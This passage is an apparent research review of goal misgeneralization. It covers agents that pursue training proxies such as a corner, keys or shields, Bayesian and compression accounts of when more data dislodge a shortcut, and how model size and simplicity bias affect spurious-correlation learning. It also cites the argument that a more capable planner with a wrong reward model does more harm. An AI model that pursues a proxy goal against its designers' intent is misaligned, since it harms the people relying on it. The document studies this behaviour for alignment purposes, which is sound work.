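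A maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues was less encouraging. They trained an agent, a mouse, to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner. They then trained more agents with the cheese placed randomly within a region around that corner, and increased the region's size from 1 to 16. The agents did better on fully random mazes as the region grew, but they kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. Langosco and colleagues found this somewhat surprising, since going to the corner no longer always led to the cheese.

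One explanation is that the larger region rules out one proxy and leaves another. Suppose the region is five squares on a side and the cheese is equally likely to be on any of them. The cheese is then in the exact corner in only 4% of mazes, so nearly every maze distinguishes the cheese from the corner. But a mouse that goes to the upper right and looks for cheese there would do well in every maze, so α may be close to zero for this new proxy. Distinguishing cases count against a particular proxy, so a source can have many of them for "go to the corner" and almost none for "look for cheese near the corner".

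The same paper describes an experiment in which the proxy did not perfectly match the reward even in training. An agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and opening a chest used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting keys was nearly always worthwhile. In test levels, which had twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, though half the keys were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory, which the game displays in a corner of the screen. Langosco and colleagues suggest that keys were easier to learn about because the agent came across them more often than it earned a reward.

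In a similar case from Shah and colleagues, an agent earned rewards for collecting apples in a grid where monsters could attack it and shields protected it. An agent trained on 25-step episodes collected too many shields and too few apples in longer ones. The training data contained the information needed to avoid this, since the agent sometimes earned a reward for an apple and never for a shield. But monsters were present during those short episodes, so an agent that valued shields for their own sake would still have scored well. Agents trained on 100-step episodes met situations with no monsters left, and behaved almost exactly like agents trained on the full 200 steps. Lengthening the episodes added a kind of situation that the short ones lacked, so it widened the source of data rather than just enlarging the sample.

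The clearest report that simply adding data reduces misgeneralization is anecdotal. In *STEVE-1*, Lifshitz, Paster and colleagues (2023) describe an agent that follows text and video instructions in Minecraft. They started from a model that had learned from 70,000 hours of play and trained it further on recorded games, using a clip from later in each recording as the goal. When they asked a version trained on less data to look up and punch a tree to get a wooden log, it often looked up and punched the air. A version trained on more data first walked over to a tree.

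Lifshitz and colleagues say that misgeneralization decreases with scale, but they give no counts and ask others to measure the relationship properly. The agent may also have improved partly because it became more skilled. In separate tests of wood collection, its performance stayed roughly level until about 60 million frames of training and then rose rapidly, so the earlier agent may simply have been bad at finding trees. If it did have the wrong goal, this is an example of the case where α is above zero, because recordings of ordinary play very probably include moments when punching upwards produces no wood. Even the fully trained agent sometimes generalized too broadly. After watching a clip of someone punching a cow, it might run to the nearest animal of another kind and punch that.

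### When a longer rule pays for itself

A theory of learning as compression predicts when extra data should make a learner give up a shortcut. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, imagine someone who has to send the labels for a set of images to a person who already has the images. The sender can transmit a rule for predicting the labels, followed by whatever extra information the receiver needs to correct the rule's mistakes. The total length of the message is

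$$L+nH,$$

where L is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, n is the number of cases, and H is the average number of bits per case needed to specify the labels once the receiver has the rule. The theory assumes that a learner picks the rule with the shortest total message.

With few cases, L dominates and a short, inaccurate rule wins. Each further case adds to the cost of its mistakes. Suppose the intended rule takes ΔL more bits to describe than the shortcut and saves ΔH bits per case. The two messages are equally long when

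$$n^*=\frac{\Delta L}{\Delta H}.$$

If the intended rule costs 1,000 extra bits and saves 0.01 bits per case, the learner switches at 100,000 cases.

This is the Bayesian calculation in another form. Prior odds of 2²⁰ to 1 correspond to a rule 20 bits longer. The shortcut makes extra mistakes only in distinguishing cases, so ΔH is α times the extra bits it needs for each one, or 2.54 millionths of a bit in the earlier example. Dividing 20 by that gives about 8 million cases, as before. A rule 1,000 bits longer would need nearly 400 million. If the proxy is perfectly correlated, ΔH is zero and the shorter rule is still preferred however much data there is.

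Marty and colleagues tested the theory with small networks that had to judge whether a handwritten digit was below 5. In one experiment, the digit's shape always gave the right answer, while its colour, which is much easier to learn, gave the wrong answer in a quarter of the training images. Networks trained on few images relied on colour, and those trained on more images relied on shape. A large α therefore does not stop a network trained on too little data from relying on the proxy.

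A second experiment had the opposite outcome. The experimenters flipped 15% of the labels at random, so a network judging by shape alone could be right at most 85% of the time. The images came in equal numbers from two sources that used opposite colour codes for the labels, so colour alone did not predict the label. But each image also carried one of 50 patterns specific to its source in the last column of pixels. A network that memorized all 100 patterns could work out the source, decode the colour and predict every recorded label, including the flipped ones.

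The networks relied on shape when trained on a moderate number of images, but switched to the patterns when trained on more, even though the patterns would not help with images from a new source. In this set-up, shape leaves an average of 0.61 bits of uncertainty per image and the patterns leave none, so with enough images the total saving exceeds the bits needed to memorize the patterns. Marty and colleagues conclude that there can be a range of dataset sizes large enough to rule out the easy shortcut but too small for memorizing the unreliable cue to save bits overall, which means that limiting the data can make a model more robust.

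They varied the strength of the colour cue, the rate of flipped labels and the number of patterns. The predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. Larger sets of patterns delayed the move away from shape, and a less reliable colour cue made the move to shape happen earlier. Real networks switched gradually, using both features for a while, whereas the theory predicts a sudden switch.

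The high correlation is less surprising given how they measured the length of a rule. They trained networks on images in which only one feature was informative, and added up the excess errors the networks made before their performance levelled off, so a "short" rule is one that such a network learns quickly. The experiments show that how quickly a network learns each feature alone predicts which one it will use when several are available, but not that networks search for short descriptions in some deeper sense. The networks also had only two hidden layers, and the images were tiny. The formula explains why a crossover exists, but it can't yet be used to locate one in a realistic case, because nobody has computed ΔL for a goal that a large model might learn.

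### When mistakes outnumber distinguishing cases

In the Bayesian example, 8 million training cases include about 800,000 with wrong feedback and only eight that distinguish the goals. The ideal learner copes with this easily, because only mistakes in the eight distinguishing cases affect the odds.

In a real training run, it would be harder to distinguish the proxy from the intended goal. With 10% random errors, even a perfect model of the intended goal would leave 0.47 bits of uncertainty per case, and a model of the proxy would leave only 2.54 millionths of a bit more. No one would notice this difference on a loss curve, and a run that stopped near the optimum could end with either goal.

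Cleaning the data could make things worse. Suppose developers look for labelling errors by flagging every case where the feedback disagrees with a model that follows the proxy. This method would flag correct feedback in distinguishing cases along with the errors. Fewer than one in 100,000 of the flagged cases would be a real distinguishing case, and deleting them all would bring α almost to zero.

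Random errors are also the easy kind. The people or programs that grade behaviour may be most likely to go wrong in exactly the unusual cases where the goals differ. If one case in 10,000 is distinguishing, a grader could favour the proxy in every such case and still be right 99.99% of the time. A less extreme bias is enough to reverse the effect of more data. Suppose the feedback favours the proxy in 60% of distinguishing cases, while the learner goes on assuming an error rate of 10%. Each distinguishing case then moves the odds by an average of

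$$0.4\times 3.17-0.6\times 3.17=-0.63\text{ bits},$$

so the learner becomes more confident in the proxy as the data grow.

The maze experiments avoid this problem because the program that runs the game tracks where the cheese is. Abdel Sadek and colleagues explicitly assume that the reward is reliable on distinguishing levels, and they acknowledge that real reward functions may be wrong in such corner cases. Their thresholds of 1% and 10% therefore apply to training with perfect feedback, and systems that learn from fallible graders may need a larger share of these levels.

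## What more parameters change when the data stay fixed

A larger network can't make up for missing or rare distinguishing cases by ruling out more goals, because adding parameters excludes no goal that already fitted the data. The argument about perfectly correlated proxies assumed this, and it is easy to prove. But the proof doesn't show which of those goals a larger network will learn, and most experiments on network size bear on that question.

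### A larger network keeps every solution

Let H be the set of functions that a network can compute with some setting of its parameters. Let L(f) be the loss of a function f on the training cases, and ε the highest loss that the developers will accept. The acceptable solutions are

$$S(H)=\{f\in H: L(f)\le\varepsilon\}.$$

If the large network can compute everything that the small one can, then

$$H_{\text{small}}\subseteq H_{\text{large}}\;\Rightarrow\; S(H_{\text{small}})\subseteq S(H_{\text{large}}),$$

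because a function has the same loss on the same cases whichever network computes it. The set of solutions can grow or stay the same, but it can't shrink.

A network enlarged in the usual ways can still compute every function it could before. A wider layer can reproduce a narrower one by setting the weights out of its new units to zero, and in many designs an extra layer can pass its input on unchanged. A higher parameter count alone does not guarantee this, because a deeper network with much narrower layers might have more parameters and still be unable to compute some functions that the original could.

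The standard ε also has to stay fixed. If the large network scores 99% where the small one scored 90%, developers may start rejecting solutions they used to accept. But a stricter standard rules out a proxy only if pursuing the proxy scores worse than pursuing the intended goal, which never happens when the two are perfectly correlated.

In the linear example, suppose a small program can use x, the progress to the right, but not z, the progress towards the coin. Its only solution is the proxy, y = x. A larger program that also has a weight for z can express the intended rule, y = z, but it can still express y = x and infinitely many mixtures of the two. The extra parameter makes the intended rule possible, but the training score does not rank that rule above the others.

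Which mixture the program returns depends on how the new parameters connect to the inputs. Suppose k weights read x and m weights read z. The minimum-norm solution makes them all equal, at 1/(k + m). If the agent then goes three steps right without approaching the coin, the correct prediction is 0, and the programs differ:

| Weights reading x | Weights reading z | Prediction when x = 3, z = 0 |
|---|---|---|
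| 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.7 |
| 1 | 9 | 0.3 |

All four programs fit the training rows perfectly. The last two have ten parameters each, but one mostly follows the proxy and the other mostly follows the coin. So size can matter a great deal, but the number of parameters alone doesn't determine whether a program favors the proxy or the coin. Whether larger neural networks lean more towards simple features is a separate empirical question.

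### Equal scores, different behaviour

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) examines how much the choice among equally good solutions matters in practice.

Small models can also be underspecified, meaning that many different solutions fit the training data equally well. "Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning" gives the example of a standard epidemic model with two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the average number of days D a person stays infectious. Infections initially grow at a rate of β − 1/D, so early data determine only that difference. The values β = 1.3 and D = 1 give a growth rate of 0.3 per day, and so do β = 0.35 and D = 20. About 3% of the population is infected at the peak in the first case, and about 58% in the second.

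D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a large and common image classifier, on ImageNet photographs, changing only the random seed. They tested the copies on corrupted versions of the test photographs and on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual positions and settings. They did the same with 30 copies of BiT, a larger classifier that started from a network pretrained on another image collection.

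| Test images | ResNet-50: mean accuracy (standard deviation) | BiT: mean accuracy (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

Accuracy varied more than 20 times as much across the ResNet-50 copies on pixelated images as on ordinary ones, and a copy's accuracy on ordinary images poorly predicted its accuracy on the corrupted ones. BiT did better on every test, but its copies still varied, and on images with altered contrast they varied more than the ResNet-50 copies. BiT had both more parameters and more varied training data, so the comparison can't show which of the two helped.

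Most of these tests measure skill under difficult conditions, but one test of language models comes closer to measuring a goal. The models had to decide which of two people a pronoun referred to, where one was named by profession. The wording determined the answer, but a model could also rely on stereotypes about which professions women and men have. D'Amour and colleagues built 100 models from five pretraining runs of BERT, a language model with 340 million parameters, and 20 fine-tuning runs on each. Accuracy on the ordinary task ranged only from 96.0% to 96.5%, while the correlation between a model's gender associations and the real share of women in each profession ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. The random seed therefore affected how far a model relied on stereotypes, but the ordinary score barely reflected the difference.

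They also analysed a simple network mathematically, in the limit where the numbers of units and data points both become very large. Two networks with different random weights in the first layer have the same error on ordinary cases. But a small shift in the inputs chosen to increase one network's error can roughly triple it, while leaving the other's almost unchanged.

### Memorizing the exceptions

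Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, found a setting where a larger network learns a worse rule, which the results above do not show. They used two sets of images in which a misleading cue usually matches the right answer. In Waterbirds, the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and the background usually matches the bird. In CelebA, the task is to tell whether a person has blond hair, which is more common among the women in these photographs.

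Waterbirds has 4,795 training images, and only 56 show a waterbird on land. Sagawa and colleagues therefore reweighted the training loss so that each combination of label and cue had the same total weight. They increased model size and measured the worst-group error, which is the highest error rate among these combinations.

On CelebA, the smallest network had a worst-group error of 25.6%. As the networks grew large enough to fit every training image, their worst-group error on new images rose above 60%. On Waterbirds, the lowest worst-group error was 26.6%, from a small model that still made mistakes on the training images, while the models large enough to fit every training image had at least 42.4%. Average error fell with size on both datasets, so developers who looked only at the average would have chosen the larger models.

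This happens because a large network can memorize. A small network that relies on the background misclassifies waterbirds on land, and the reweighting makes those mistakes add heavily to the training loss, so it does better by learning to recognize the birds themselves. A large network can rely on the background and also memorize the right answer for each of the 56 training images of waterbirds on land, using accidental details of those images. That leaves no training error to correct, but the memorized details don't help it classify new waterbirds on land.

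Following the bird might also require some memorizing, because some birds are hard to recognize. Sagawa and colleagues suggest that large networks tend towards whichever solution requires less memorizing. Their simulation had 3,000 cases, and the cue was right in 90% of them. The true signal was noisy enough that a rule based on it alone would get about 16% wrong. By a rough count, a network that follows the cue must memorize 300 cases and one that follows the true signal about 480, so a large network would tend to follow the cue. If the cue were right only half the time, following it would mean memorizing 1,500 cases, and the network would tend to follow the true signal instead. In the simulations with evenly balanced groups, larger models did have lower worst-group error than small ones.

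They prove a version of this for a linear model that has extra "noise" inputs to memorize with. Let n be the number of training cases and m the number of exceptions. For weights w that fit every case,

$$\|w_{\text{cue}}\|^2\le c_1+c_2\,m,\qquad \|w_{\text{true}}\|^2\ge c_3\,n,$$

where the constants don't depend on m or n. The first bound holds for at least one solution that uses the cue and ignores the true signal, and the second for every solution that does the reverse. If m is a small enough fraction of n, the minimum-norm solution therefore favours the cue. In their theorem, at most one case in 2,001 is an exception. A model with enough noise inputs then gets at least two thirds of its worst group wrong, while a model with none can get less than a quarter wrong.

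Reweighting does not help the large model once it fits every case, because the losses are then all close to zero and multiplying some of them by a large number changes little. In the linear setting, training leads to the same classifier with or without the weights. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, still say that a few exceptions do not stop a network from learning a shortcut, because it can easily overfit them.

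Discarding data to raise the share of exceptions worked much better. Sagawa and colleagues cut every group down to the size of the smallest. In Waterbirds this leaves 56 images in each of four groups, so half of the images show a bird against the wrong background. In CelebA it leaves only 3.4% of the training images, but a large network trained on those had a worst-group error of 15.1%, lower than that of the best small network trained on all the images. The two networks had about the same average error.

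This agrees with the proof about nested networks. Sagawa and colleagues observe that a large network could learn the pattern that the small one found and memorize the rest. The better solution is still available, but training produces a different one. The mechanism requires exceptions to memorize, so it applies only to imperfectly correlated proxies. If α is zero, following the proxy requires no memorizing at any size, and the mechanism gives no reason to expect a small network to avoid the proxy more than a large one would.

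### What pretraining changes

Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, reached a more favourable conclusion about size. They trained without reweighting, since developers often don't know which cases are the exceptions. They varied the depth and width of several kinds of image network and of BERT, starting some from random weights and others from pretrained ones. Besides Waterbirds and CelebA, they used MultiNLI, where a model judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Words such as "no" and "never" are the misleading cue in MultiNLI, because sentences containing them are usually labelled as contradictions.

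| Study | Training | What grew | Effect of size on the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sagawa and colleagues | reweighted | image network (CelebA) or a layer on top of a fixed one (Waterbirds) | much worse |
| Sagawa and colleagues | ordinary | the same | poor at every size |
| Pham and colleagues | ordinary, from random weights | the whole network | little change |
| Pham and colleagues | ordinary, from pretrained weights | the whole network | better on Waterbirds and MultiNLI, little change on CelebA |

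The two papers contradict each other less than their titles suggest. In the experiments by Sagawa and colleagues, larger models did worse only when reweighting had made the small models perform well. With ordinary training, the worst-group error was above 50% on CelebA and about 44% on Waterbirds at every model size. Pham and colleagues also found that size had little effect in networks trained from scratch.

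Pretraining accounts for the improvement. Sagawa and colleagues also used a pretrained network for Waterbirds, but they kept it fixed and enlarged their models by adding random combinations of its outputs. The larger models could memorize more but had no better information about birds. Pham and colleagues enlarged the pretrained network itself, and on Waterbirds they report a worst-group error about 18% lower with 152 layers than with 18.

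They leave the reason to future work. A larger pretrained network may already have features that pick out the bird more reliably, so that following the bird requires less memorizing. If the true signal in the simulation had been wrong in 5% of cases instead of 16%, following it would have required memorizing only 150 cases, compared with 300 for the cue. If so, extra parameters help because they let the network learn more in pretraining.

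Increasing model size was still much less effective than changing what training rewards. Pham and colleagues list a worst-group accuracy of 39.5% on Waterbirds for ordinary training, against 84.6% in earlier work with a method that concentrates on whichever group currently has the highest loss. The models were not matched, but the gap is large. The method requires someone to label the groups, which means they must already have noticed the misleading cue.

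### Newer and larger models

These experiments used image classifiers and early language models, all tiny by the standards of 2026. Murray, Qi and colleagues make a more recent comparison in *Chunky Post-Training* (2026), using Tülu 3, a family of open language models whose developers released the fine-tuning data. About 250 of the examples train the model to deny false claims about inventions, such as that James Watt invented the airplane. A model could fit those examples by denying only false claims, or by denying any claim phrased that way. Tülu 3 learned something like the second rule, and would deny even the true claim that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod.

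Murray and colleagues compared versions with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, all fine-tuned on the same examples. They tested for three other accidental patterns: short answers to questions in Malay or Indonesian, Python code with no introduction when the request used a particular phrase, and a certain format for solving maths problems that came with a character's backstory. They added each trigger to a set of prompts and measured how much more often the behaviour appeared. All three models had learned all three patterns. The smallest showed them most consistently, but there was no clear trend with size. These patterns are habits of style more than goals, and there are only three of them, but they persisted in a model with roughly fifty times as many parameters as the smallest.

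Better prediction need not remove a model's reliance on a misleading cue. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, a 2025 analysis of ordinary training, proves a trade-off between that reliance and test loss. Relying on the cue can improve predictions on cases from the training distribution, so a network may get better at those cases and still rely on it.

A different line of work asks whether larger models fail consistently at all. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, put the same question to a model at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

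$$\text{error}=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}.$$

Bias is the part of a model's error that comes from giving the same wrong answer each time, and variance is the part that comes from giving different answers. Variance's share of the total error is called "error-incoherence". In the Qwen3 family of language models, with up to 32 billion parameters, this share fell on easy questions as the models got larger. On the hardest questions it stayed level or rose, though the trend was noisy. The researchers who ran these tests expect failures of very capable systems to look more like industrial accidents than like steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

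That would be good news about proxies, but the measure can't establish it. If squared bias falls from 0.30 to 0.05 while variance stays at 0.10, incoherence, the share of error due to variance, rises from 25% to 67% even though the model is no more erratic. Hägele and colleagues also did not test a choice between two goals that both fit the training data. A model that always follows a proxy would show no error until it met a case where the proxy and the intended goal require different behavior.

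The most direct test would be to train agents of several sizes on the same CoinRun levels, move the coin, and count how often each agent goes for it. Cobbe and colleagues varied network size but never moved the coin. No known study varies an agent's size and measures which goal it pursues, though one may well exist.

### A better world model and the wrong goal

Extra parameters could also make a system's wrong goal more harmful without changing the goal. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) argues this for agents that plan with two learned models. The transition model predicts the state that follows an action, and the reward model estimates how much reward each state brings. PlaNet, an existing agent, for example, generates many sequences of actions, predicts where each would lead, and prefers those with the highest estimated reward.

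A better transition model makes such an agent more competent in unfamiliar situations, but if the reward model is wrong, the agent plans more competently towards the wrong outcome. Suppose that outcome is worth −1 to the designers, doing nothing is worth 0, and the agent succeeds 30% of the time. Its average result is −0.3. With a transition model good enough to succeed 90% of the time, the average drops to −0.9. Shah and colleagues' agent had this kind of problem when it skilfully followed the wrong guide and did worse than if it had stood still.

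Ngo and colleagues present this as an argument, not an experimental result. The argument assumes that the transition model improves while the reward model stays wrong. That is easy to imagine in a system with separate models, but many agents, including those in CoinRun, have no such division. In these agents, extra parameters might improve how they represent the intended goal as well as how they pursue it. But if a proxy correlated perfectly with the intended goal during training, training would still not push the agent to use the better representation.

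Greater skill might also change the training data, because in reinforcement learning an agent's actions partly determine which situations it meets. In the game with apples, shields and monsters, agents trained on short episodes never learned what to do once the monsters were gone. A more capable agent might clear the monsters early enough to learn this. In CoinRun, however, no amount of skill would produce a situation that distinguishes between the possible goals.

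## Simplicity bias and how it changes with network size

When a network can represent both the intended goal and a proxy that fits the training data equally well, inductive bias or chance determines which one it learns. The best-studied inductive bias is *simplicity bias*, the tendency of neural networks to fit data with simple functions. If this bias gets stronger as networks grow, extra parameters could affect which goal a system learns, even though they don't rule out any goals. But researchers use "simple" in at least four ways, and each depends on the network or on the language chosen to describe functions.

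### What "simple" can mean

One meaning is a short description. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a function is the length of the shortest program that computes it in a chosen programming language. No general method can compute this length, so researchers substitute something they can measure, such as the size of a compressed file. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, uses it to limit how badly a model can do on new cases. Suppose a trained model compresses to C bits, it had n independent training cases, and its error on any case lies between 0 and 1. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

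$$\text{expected error}\le\text{training error}+\sqrt{\frac{C\ln 2+2\ln C+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

For a million bits and 100 million cases, the last term is about 0.06 at 95% confidence. Like other PAC guarantees, this one covers only the training distribution. The same guarantee therefore applies to a model that follows the intended goal and to an equally compressible model that follows a proxy perfectly correlated with that goal in training.

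The length also depends on the language. A program that translates one language into another has a fixed length, so switching languages can change a function's complexity by only a limited amount. But if one rule is 20 bits shorter than another and the translator takes 1,000 bits, the order could reverse in the new language. Wilson measures length given the network's architecture, which in effect makes the architecture part of the language.

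Another meaning of simplicity bias concerns how many parameter settings produce each function. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, studied a small network with seven yes-or-no inputs and one yes-or-no output. There are 2¹²⁸ functions of this kind, and the network could express almost all of them. They set its parameters at random up to 10 billion times and recorded which function came out. Some functions came up many times, though a sample of that size would almost certainly contain no repeats if every function were equally likely. According to the curve fitted to their frequencies, the most common function takes up about 1% of all settings, and the rarest takes up a share some 39 orders of magnitude smaller.

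The common functions were also easy to compress. Valle Pérez and colleagues explain this with a general result about input-output maps:

$$P(f)\le 2^{-aK(f)+b}.$$

P(f) is the probability that random parameters produce the function f, K(f) is the approximate description length of f, and a and b depend on the network. Each extra bit of description lowers the upper bound on P(f) by a factor of 2ᵃ. The bound connects the two meanings for networks with random parameters. To apply it to trained networks, Valle Pérez and colleagues assume that training is almost equally likely to reach any parameter setting that fits the data.

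Other researchers call a pattern simple if it has a *low frequency*, meaning that it varies slowly. In an image, shading is low-frequency and fine texture is high-frequency. Which patterns a network learns easily depends on how it receives its input. *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (Yu, Maddix and colleagues, 2025) compared two versions of a forecasting model on signals combining a slow wave and a fast one. The version that read 16 values at a time largely failed to capture the fast wave, while the version that read one value at a time did much better.

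Finally, "simple" can refer to what a network learns first. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) describes experiments by Kalimeris and colleagues in which networks first fit what a linear classifier could explain, then refined the fit with more complex functions. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves that a simplified network initially learns a misleading cue faster than the true signal if the cue is strong and reliable enough.

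These meanings overlap. Marty and colleagues, for example, combined description length with order of learning when they measured a rule's length by how quickly a network learned it. But the measures can disagree. Valle Pérez and colleagues compared several and found that they all correlated, though some captured regularities that others missed. The strength of the bias also varies with architecture. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) builds on earlier work about Transformers, the architecture behind most language models. In that work, Transformers had such an extreme bias on certain yes-or-no functions that researchers could construct noisy datasets from which the models failed to learn.

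### Digits and vehicles

Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that "feature" has no general, rigorous definition, which is why researchers often test simplicity bias on partly artificial images. The best-known set is MNIST-CIFAR. Harshay Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, made it by placing a handwritten digit from MNIST above a photograph of a vehicle from CIFAR. Every image in one class shows a 0 and a car, and every image in the other shows a 1 and a truck. For a developer who wanted a vehicle classifier, the digit would be a proxy that correlates perfectly with the vehicle.

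They trained four kinds of image network on 50,000 of these images, then replaced one half of each test image with the same half of a randomly chosen image. When the vehicles were randomized, all four networks still separated the classes perfectly. When the digits were randomized, they scored between 0.50 and 0.53 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. One of these networks reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the vehicles alone, so the vehicles were not too hard to learn. Other pairs of digits and vehicles gave the same result.

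*Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) repeats the experiment. Accuracy was about 99.9% with random vehicles and 48% with random digits. Adding a penalty for complex functions made no difference, as expected when the unwanted feature is the simpler one.

The four original networks differed in design as well as size, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of size. Harshay Shah and colleagues varied size on artificial data. They defined an input's simplicity by the fewest straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the classes using that input. One input needed only one piece, while the others needed several because the two classes alternated in bands. When a network with 2,000 hidden units was given the simple input and 249 banded ones, it used only the simple one.

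In a harder test, the simple input could predict the label only 95% of the time, while every banded input could predict it perfectly. Networks with one or two layers of 100 to 300 units still relied on the simple input. They scored 94% to 95% on new cases, with no clear benefit from size. They scored at least 98% on the training cases, so they had presumably memorized many of the exceptions, as Sagawa and colleagues found with their large networks. A proof by Harshay Shah and colleagues also covers some networks with many more hidden units than inputs.

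Learning the digit first may keep a network from learning the vehicle later. With the usual classification loss, each training case pushes on the network in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability that the network gives the right label. At the start, p is about 0.5. Once the digit has raised it to 0.999, the push is 500 times smaller, so there is little push left to learn about vehicles. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves a stronger effect when the true rule is whether two inputs differ. A simpler misleading cue competes with the true signal and eventually suppresses it, and the cue always dominates when its correlation with the label is as strong as possible.

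### Getting networks to use the vehicle

Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, first trained a small four-layer network normally on the same images. Yunis then identified the three strongest directions in each weight matrix, which seem to hold the features the network relies on most, and trained a new network from scratch without access to those directions. Yunis repeated this for many rounds, blocking more directions each time.

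In the early rounds, swapping in the other class's digit made nearly every answer wrong, while swapping the vehicle had almost no effect. In later rounds, swapping the vehicle produced error rates above 70%. The networks now relied on the vehicle, although the training images were the same and the digit and vehicle always indicated the same class. They also made more mistakes on ordinary images, because vehicles are harder to classify.

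Yunis also tested whether the networks carried information about the vehicle internally, using a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a network's internal values. The probe was used to tell cars from trucks from the middle layers of five networks. It was right 65% of the time for networks from early rounds and 69% for networks from late rounds, compared with 50% for guessing. So networks whose answers did not depend on the vehicle still carried some information about it. Yunis cautions that these figures are probably high, because the probe was nearly as large as the original network. Layers with random weights would also pass on some information about the picture, so the 65% does not show that training had taught the networks to recognize vehicles.

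The blocking procedure does not need cases that distinguish between the features. It produces networks that rely on different features, but the developers still need some way to choose the one that relies on the feature they want. The procedure also did not extend well to harder image tasks, where groups of networks trained this way reached 30.4% accuracy on a related task, compared with 29.8% for groups that differed only in their random starting weights.

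Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, instead changed the network's *activation function*, the fixed rule that each unit applies to its input before passing on the result. The most common one, ReLU, turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Harshay Shah and colleagues had found that networks with any of four standard activation functions relied on the simplest feature. Teney and colleagues used an algorithm to design new ones.

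Teney and colleagues also combined digits with photographs in their images, but they used ten classes, so chance accuracy was 10%. With ReLU, the network relied on the digits, and its accuracy was no better than chance when only the photograph was informative. An activation function designed for photographs made the network rely more on them, and one designed for digits had the opposite effect. They conclude that simplicity bias depends on the match between architecture and data, and that gradient descent does not inevitably produce it.

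Even with this change, accuracy on the photographs stayed below that of a network trained on images where only the photograph was informative, and a network that trained for long enough went back to relying mainly on simple features. The algorithm also required separate validation images, in which only one half predicted the label, to determine which feature to favour. These images are distinguishing cases, which the developers used to design the network instead of to train it.

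### Whether larger networks have a stronger bias

Suppose two goals fit the training data equally well, and treat the bound from Valle Pérez and colleagues as if it were an exact formula. The odds in favour of the simpler goal are then

$$\frac{P(\text{simpler})}{P(\text{more complex})}=2^{a\,\Delta K},$$

where ΔK is the difference in description length. A stronger bias means a larger a. If the goals differ by 10 bits, the odds are 32 to 1 when a = 0.5 and 1,024 to 1 when a = 1. Data that fit both goals leave these odds unchanged. A stronger bias would therefore make the result of training more predictable without changing which goal it favours, and if the proxy is simpler, the proxy becomes more likely. Size could also change ΔK itself, even its sign, because simplicity is relative to the network. That would be a change in the direction of the bias rather than its strength.

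Researchers could measure the strength of the simplicity bias by training many networks of each size with different random seeds and counting how many follow the simpler feature. A rise from 75% to 97% would mean the odds had increased from 3:1 to about 32:1. The original MNIST-CIFAR images are unsuitable for this test because every ordinary network already relies on the digit.

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh and colleagues (2024) propose that deep networks are biased towards simple fits and that "the bigger the model, the stronger the bias". A billion-parameter network could represent the same mapping in many more ways than a million-parameter one, but they suggest that its stronger simplicity bias steers training away from the unusual ones, so large networks converge on a smaller set of solutions. This is part of a wider hypothesis that capable networks, including those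 trained on different kinds of data such as images and text, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality.

Their main evidence is that different networks' internal representations become more alike as the networks become more capable. But this similarity can have causes other than a growing preference for simplicity. Networks can also agree on a proxy, as the four that relied on the digit in MNIST-CIFAR did. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises a similar objection, that what the hypothesis counts as genuine representation may be spurious correlation.

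Some of the agreement may also come from the way researchers measure it. Gröger and colleagues, in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), estimated how alike two networks would look by chance. According to the summary of their results in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), larger models can get higher similarity scores for reasons unrelated to convergence, and the upward trend in several overall measures of similarity largely disappeared once they corrected for this. The trend remained clear in measures of whether two networks treat the same items as close neighbours, but the distances between those neighbours did not match in the same way.

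Neighbour agreement depends on the size of the collection. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) compares image and text networks on collections ranging from 1,024 items to millions. Agreement about a small, fixed number of nearest neighbours fell as the collection grew, but it stayed stable when the number of neighbours was set at 1% of the collection. The ten nearest items are about 1% of 1,024 but 0.001% of a million. Image and text networks therefore seem to agree more about broad groupings than about fine distinctions, and a proxy and an intended goal may differ only in a fine distinction.

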